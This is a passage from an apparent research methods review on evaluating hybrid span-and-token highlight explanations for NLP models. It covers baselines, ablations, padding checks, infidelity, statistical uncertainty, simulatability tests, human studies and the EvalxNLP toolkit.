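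| | Comprehensiveness | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| One random two-word span per sentence | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| The verb phrase in each sentence | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The verb-phrase rule produces the same highlight as the span explanation, although it uses no information about the model. A high F1 is therefore weak evidence for a hybrid unless the hybrid also beats such a rule on comprehensiveness.

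For explanations that link two texts, a further baseline tests whether the links matter. Ray Choudhury and colleagues kept one human-annotated span and paired it with a random phrase from the other text. For short annotated spans, the models relied more on the relations most relevant to the label than on these half-random pairs, except for entailment in SNLI. The same test could be applied to the pairs a hybrid method produces. If replacing one side of a pair makes no difference, the model may be relying on only one of the texts.

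Ablations, which remove one component of a method, show whether both components of the hybrid are needed. The team should run the hybrid once without its spans and once without its separate tokens, refilling the budget each time so that the highlight stays the same length. Without refilling, dropping "bench" and "park" from the six-token hybrid would raise F1 from 0.80 to 1.00 only because the highlight is shorter.

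When a design fills its budget with spans and then tokens, these ablations reproduce the methods it combines. Another useful test is to shift each span by one word. "Is sleeping" and "is running" then become "sleeping on" and "running in", which preserves the span lengths but lowers F1 to 0.40. If shifting the spans didn't lower agreement on real data, the phrase boundaries would not be contributing to that agreement.

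### Checking for padding

A highlight can score well on both measures while including reasons that the model didn't use, like the complaint about length in the film review that the model judged by the word "Iran". Masking each highlighted token or span in turn should expose such padding, but it also flags redundant words, so the check needs a second part that masks the whole highlight and restores one unit at a time. For a unit u in a highlight R:

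loss = p(x) − p(x without u)

recovery = p(x without R, but with u restored) − p(x without R)

A unit matters if either number exceeds a threshold. The next table shows why both are necessary.

| Highlighted unit | Loss | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| "great", when the highlight also contains "superb" | 0 | 0.40 |
| One of two words that the model needs together | 0.40 | 0 |
| "disappointed", when the model relied only on "Iran" | 0 | 0 |

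Masking any words may change the probability slightly, so the team can set the threshold by applying the same check to random unhighlighted text of the same length. It should report the share of units that matter. In the review, this is one of three, because "Iran" matters but "disappointed" and "it's so short" do not. In the six-token hybrid, all four units matter, but only four of the six tokens do, because the two "is" tokens have no effect. Reporting the share of tokens as well as the share of units distinguishes words that complete a phrase from reasons the model never used.

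The check can still miss words that matter. If any two of three words are enough for a prediction, neither removing one nor restoring one changes the probability. A low share is therefore a reason to inspect the highlights rather than delete the units automatically.

### Explanations with two layers

If an explanation shades the tokens inside each span, the team has to decide before testing which words count as highlighted. Suppose the spans are "is sleeping", "is running" and "a bench", with the words "sleeping", "running" and "bench" shaded dark. The six visible words have a comprehensiveness of 0.65 and an F1 of 0.80. The three dark words have the same comprehensiveness but an F1 of only 0.57. A team that masked the dark words but compared all the visible words with the human highlights could report 0.65 and 0.80 for what seemed a three-token explanation. Counting every word with a coloured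 background avoids this, because readers see all of them.

The shading then needs its own test. One option is infidelity, a measure that Shanklin and colleagues include in their comparison. It checks whether the scores predict the effects of changes to the input. When the changes consist of masking words, it becomes

infidelity = average of (sum of the masked words' scores − observed drop in probability)²

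Lower infidelity is better. For the review with "great" and "superb", a test might mask the first word, the second word, or both, equally often. Scores from removing one word at a time miss the drop of 0.40 when both words are removed, so their infidelity is 0.053. Shapley values of 0.20 each predict the effect of removing both words correctly but are slightly wrong for single removals, so their infidelity is 0.027. Neither set of scores is perfect, because no single number per word can describe this model.

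### Data, held-out measures and uncertainty

The data should include human highlights for single tokens, which are needed to judge the token method fairly, and for links between texts, which are needed to check whether a hybrid pairs the right words. SNLI has both, through e-SNLI and SpanEx, but a team using FEVER would have to collect token highlights.

The team should score every method against the same reference. Scoring separately against SpanEx's short and long spans shows whether a hybrid's advantage depends on annotators marking words like "is". The team should also score each annotator's highlights against the others' and leave out matches that software added. It should report wrong predictions separately because annotators justify the correct label.

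A combined method should be tested on at least one measure of faithfulness that was not used to build it. A hybrid that chooses phrases by how much their removal lowers the probability will do well on comprehensiveness. Sun's thesis reports that when Sun and colleagues trained three language models to improve their step-by-step reasoning on one measure of faithfulness at a time, the gains often failed to carry over to other measures. Highlights may behave differently. For token scores, infidelity would be a sensible held-out measure. For the highlight itself, the team could use inputs where the source of the answer is known, such as the false passages about Newport County. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* counts a failure when the model copied its answer from the passage but none of the top five tokens matches that answer.

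The results also need confidence intervals for the difference between methods on the same inputs. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.20 over 400 inputs, the 95% interval is about ±0.02, so an advantage of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. More inputs would narrow the interval, but it would still apply only to the model tested.

Retraining the classifier from different random starting points (seeds) shows whether the result holds for other models of the same kind. Suppose a hybrid's advantage across five seeds is 0.03, 0.02, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.02. The average is 0.02, but the 95% confidence interval is about −0.003 to 0.043. A team that tested only the third seed would have reported an advantage of 0.04.

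### Predicting the model's behaviour

A hybrid that passes these tests may still not help anyone understand the model. Simulatability tests whether it does, but the result depends on how the highlight appears in the input. For BERT, Sun and colleagues found that listing the highlighted words after the text worked better than putting brackets around them. Hong and Roth found a much larger difference between formats. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected evidence as one fluent sentence, the explanations improved predictions by only about 2 percentage points, compared with 14 for a fixed template that stated the most important sentence. The team should therefore test at least two formats, and use the same ones for all three methods.

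The results also depend on how many units are highlighted. When Hong and Roth increased the number from one to three, the gain from sentences rose from 13.8 to 16.9 points, while the gain from sentences combined with tokens fell slightly, from 8.6 to 8.1. The hybrid therefore fell further behind sentences alone, the better of its two components, as the explanation grew.

Researchers disagree about whether the predictor should see explanations during the test. Sun and colleagues show them, arguing that highlights add no new information. *ConSim* (2025), which tests explanations based on concepts, withholds them at that stage because they would leak the label. A simple check would be to replace every word with a placeholder, keep the highlighting, and see whether a second model can still guess the label. If it can, the pattern of highlighting reveals the label.

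Withholding explanations during the test avoids this leak, but the test then measures what the predictor has learned about the model in general, not whether a highlight explains the case at hand. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models make predictions first without explanations and then with them. This is closer to how someone would use a highlight, provided the leak check finds no leak.

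The test should include one control group that sees uninformative highlights and another that sees none. In a study of image classifiers, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that people who trained with uninformative highlights became worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who saw no explanation. Comparing a combined method only with the uninformative highlights would therefore make it look more helpful than it is.

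Simulatability can't replace the deletion tests. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) found that more correct heatmaps didn't necessarily help people predict a model's output. The study used simple patterns in time series, so the result may not apply to text. Still, two highlights could help people predict the output equally well even if one is much less faithful.

### Studies with people

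In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how 208 people used an AI fact-checker. Each participant saw eight claims, along with the AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two evidence documents they could click to open. Some participants also received a prose explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

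Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. The share who opened both was 83% among those without a prose explanation, but 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. In earlier studies, where the evidence was behind external links, people clicked the links only 10–28% of the time. The type of explanation did not significantly affect how often people followed the AI's advice.

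These explanations were prose, so the results apply only indirectly to highlights. They do suggest that readers who have the full text will often check it, which could hide differences between token, span and hybrid highlights. Sun makes a similar point about the two kinds of prose explanation. A study of highlights should therefore compare people who can read the whole text with people who see only the highlighted parts, and record what they open.

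The lower shares in the groups with explanations also suggest that an explanation can replace some reading. This is useful if the explanation contains the decisive evidence, but otherwise readers may miss that evidence. The study should include highlights that leave out important evidence, to test whether readers notice.

The question participants are asked also matters. When Warren and colleagues asked people in a pilot whether each claim was true, many read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked people whether they would use the AI's prediction instead, and added a five-minute limit. A study of highlights should likewise ask what the model would predict or whether its prediction is reliable, because people can judge a claim without using the highlight.

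Warren and colleagues calculated that they needed 207 participants for a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The difference between a hybrid and the better of the two methods it combines is probably smaller, so a study of that size could easily miss it. Showing each participant all three kinds of highlight, on different inputs, would make better use of the same number of people.

Other studies give mixed evidence on whether people want highlights. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (2023), bilingual annotators looked for differences in meaning between translations. Those who saw highlighted phrases agreed with one another more. They were also more accurate, but that difference was significant only at the 10% level. The study compared highlighted phrases with no highlights, so it doesn't show that highlighting phrases is better than highlighting separate words.

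Most participants in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, disliked word highlighting. One asked for a short note beside the highlights to explain why they were relevant, and several suggested combining a written explanation with a few highlights. A hybrid would be worth testing with and without such notes.

### What the EvalxNLP toolkit provides

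Some of the software for these tests already exists. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python toolkit with eight token attribution methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of Shapley values. The toolkit measures complexity as well as agreement, which it scores by token F1, IOU-based F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. It comes with annotated film reviews and two other annotated datasets, HateXplain and e-SNLI. A language model can turn the scores into prose for readers who find heatmaps difficult. Twenty people rated the toolkit above 3 out of 5 on every criterion, but they used it before it had the prose feature.

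The toolkit's case study shows why a team should report each measure separately. Dhaini and colleagues tested all eight methods on film reviews, and DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, led on only one of the four faithfulness measures. It ranked seventh on softened comprehensiveness and sixth on softened sufficiency, while plain gradients came first on both. Yet they conclude that DeepLIFT is the most faithful method, particularly on the softened scores. Token F1, which measures agreement, ranges only from 0.293 to 0.316, and the table has no random baseline or confidence intervals, so the ranking on agreement could be mostly noise.

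EvalxNLP can supply the token method's scores and the agreement measures for single tokens. It has no built-in method for span pairs, and it doesn't measure simulatability or agreement on links between texts. Its softened scores don't test a fixed set of words. A team testing a hybrid would therefore have to add the span method, the masking tests at matched budgets and the padding check.
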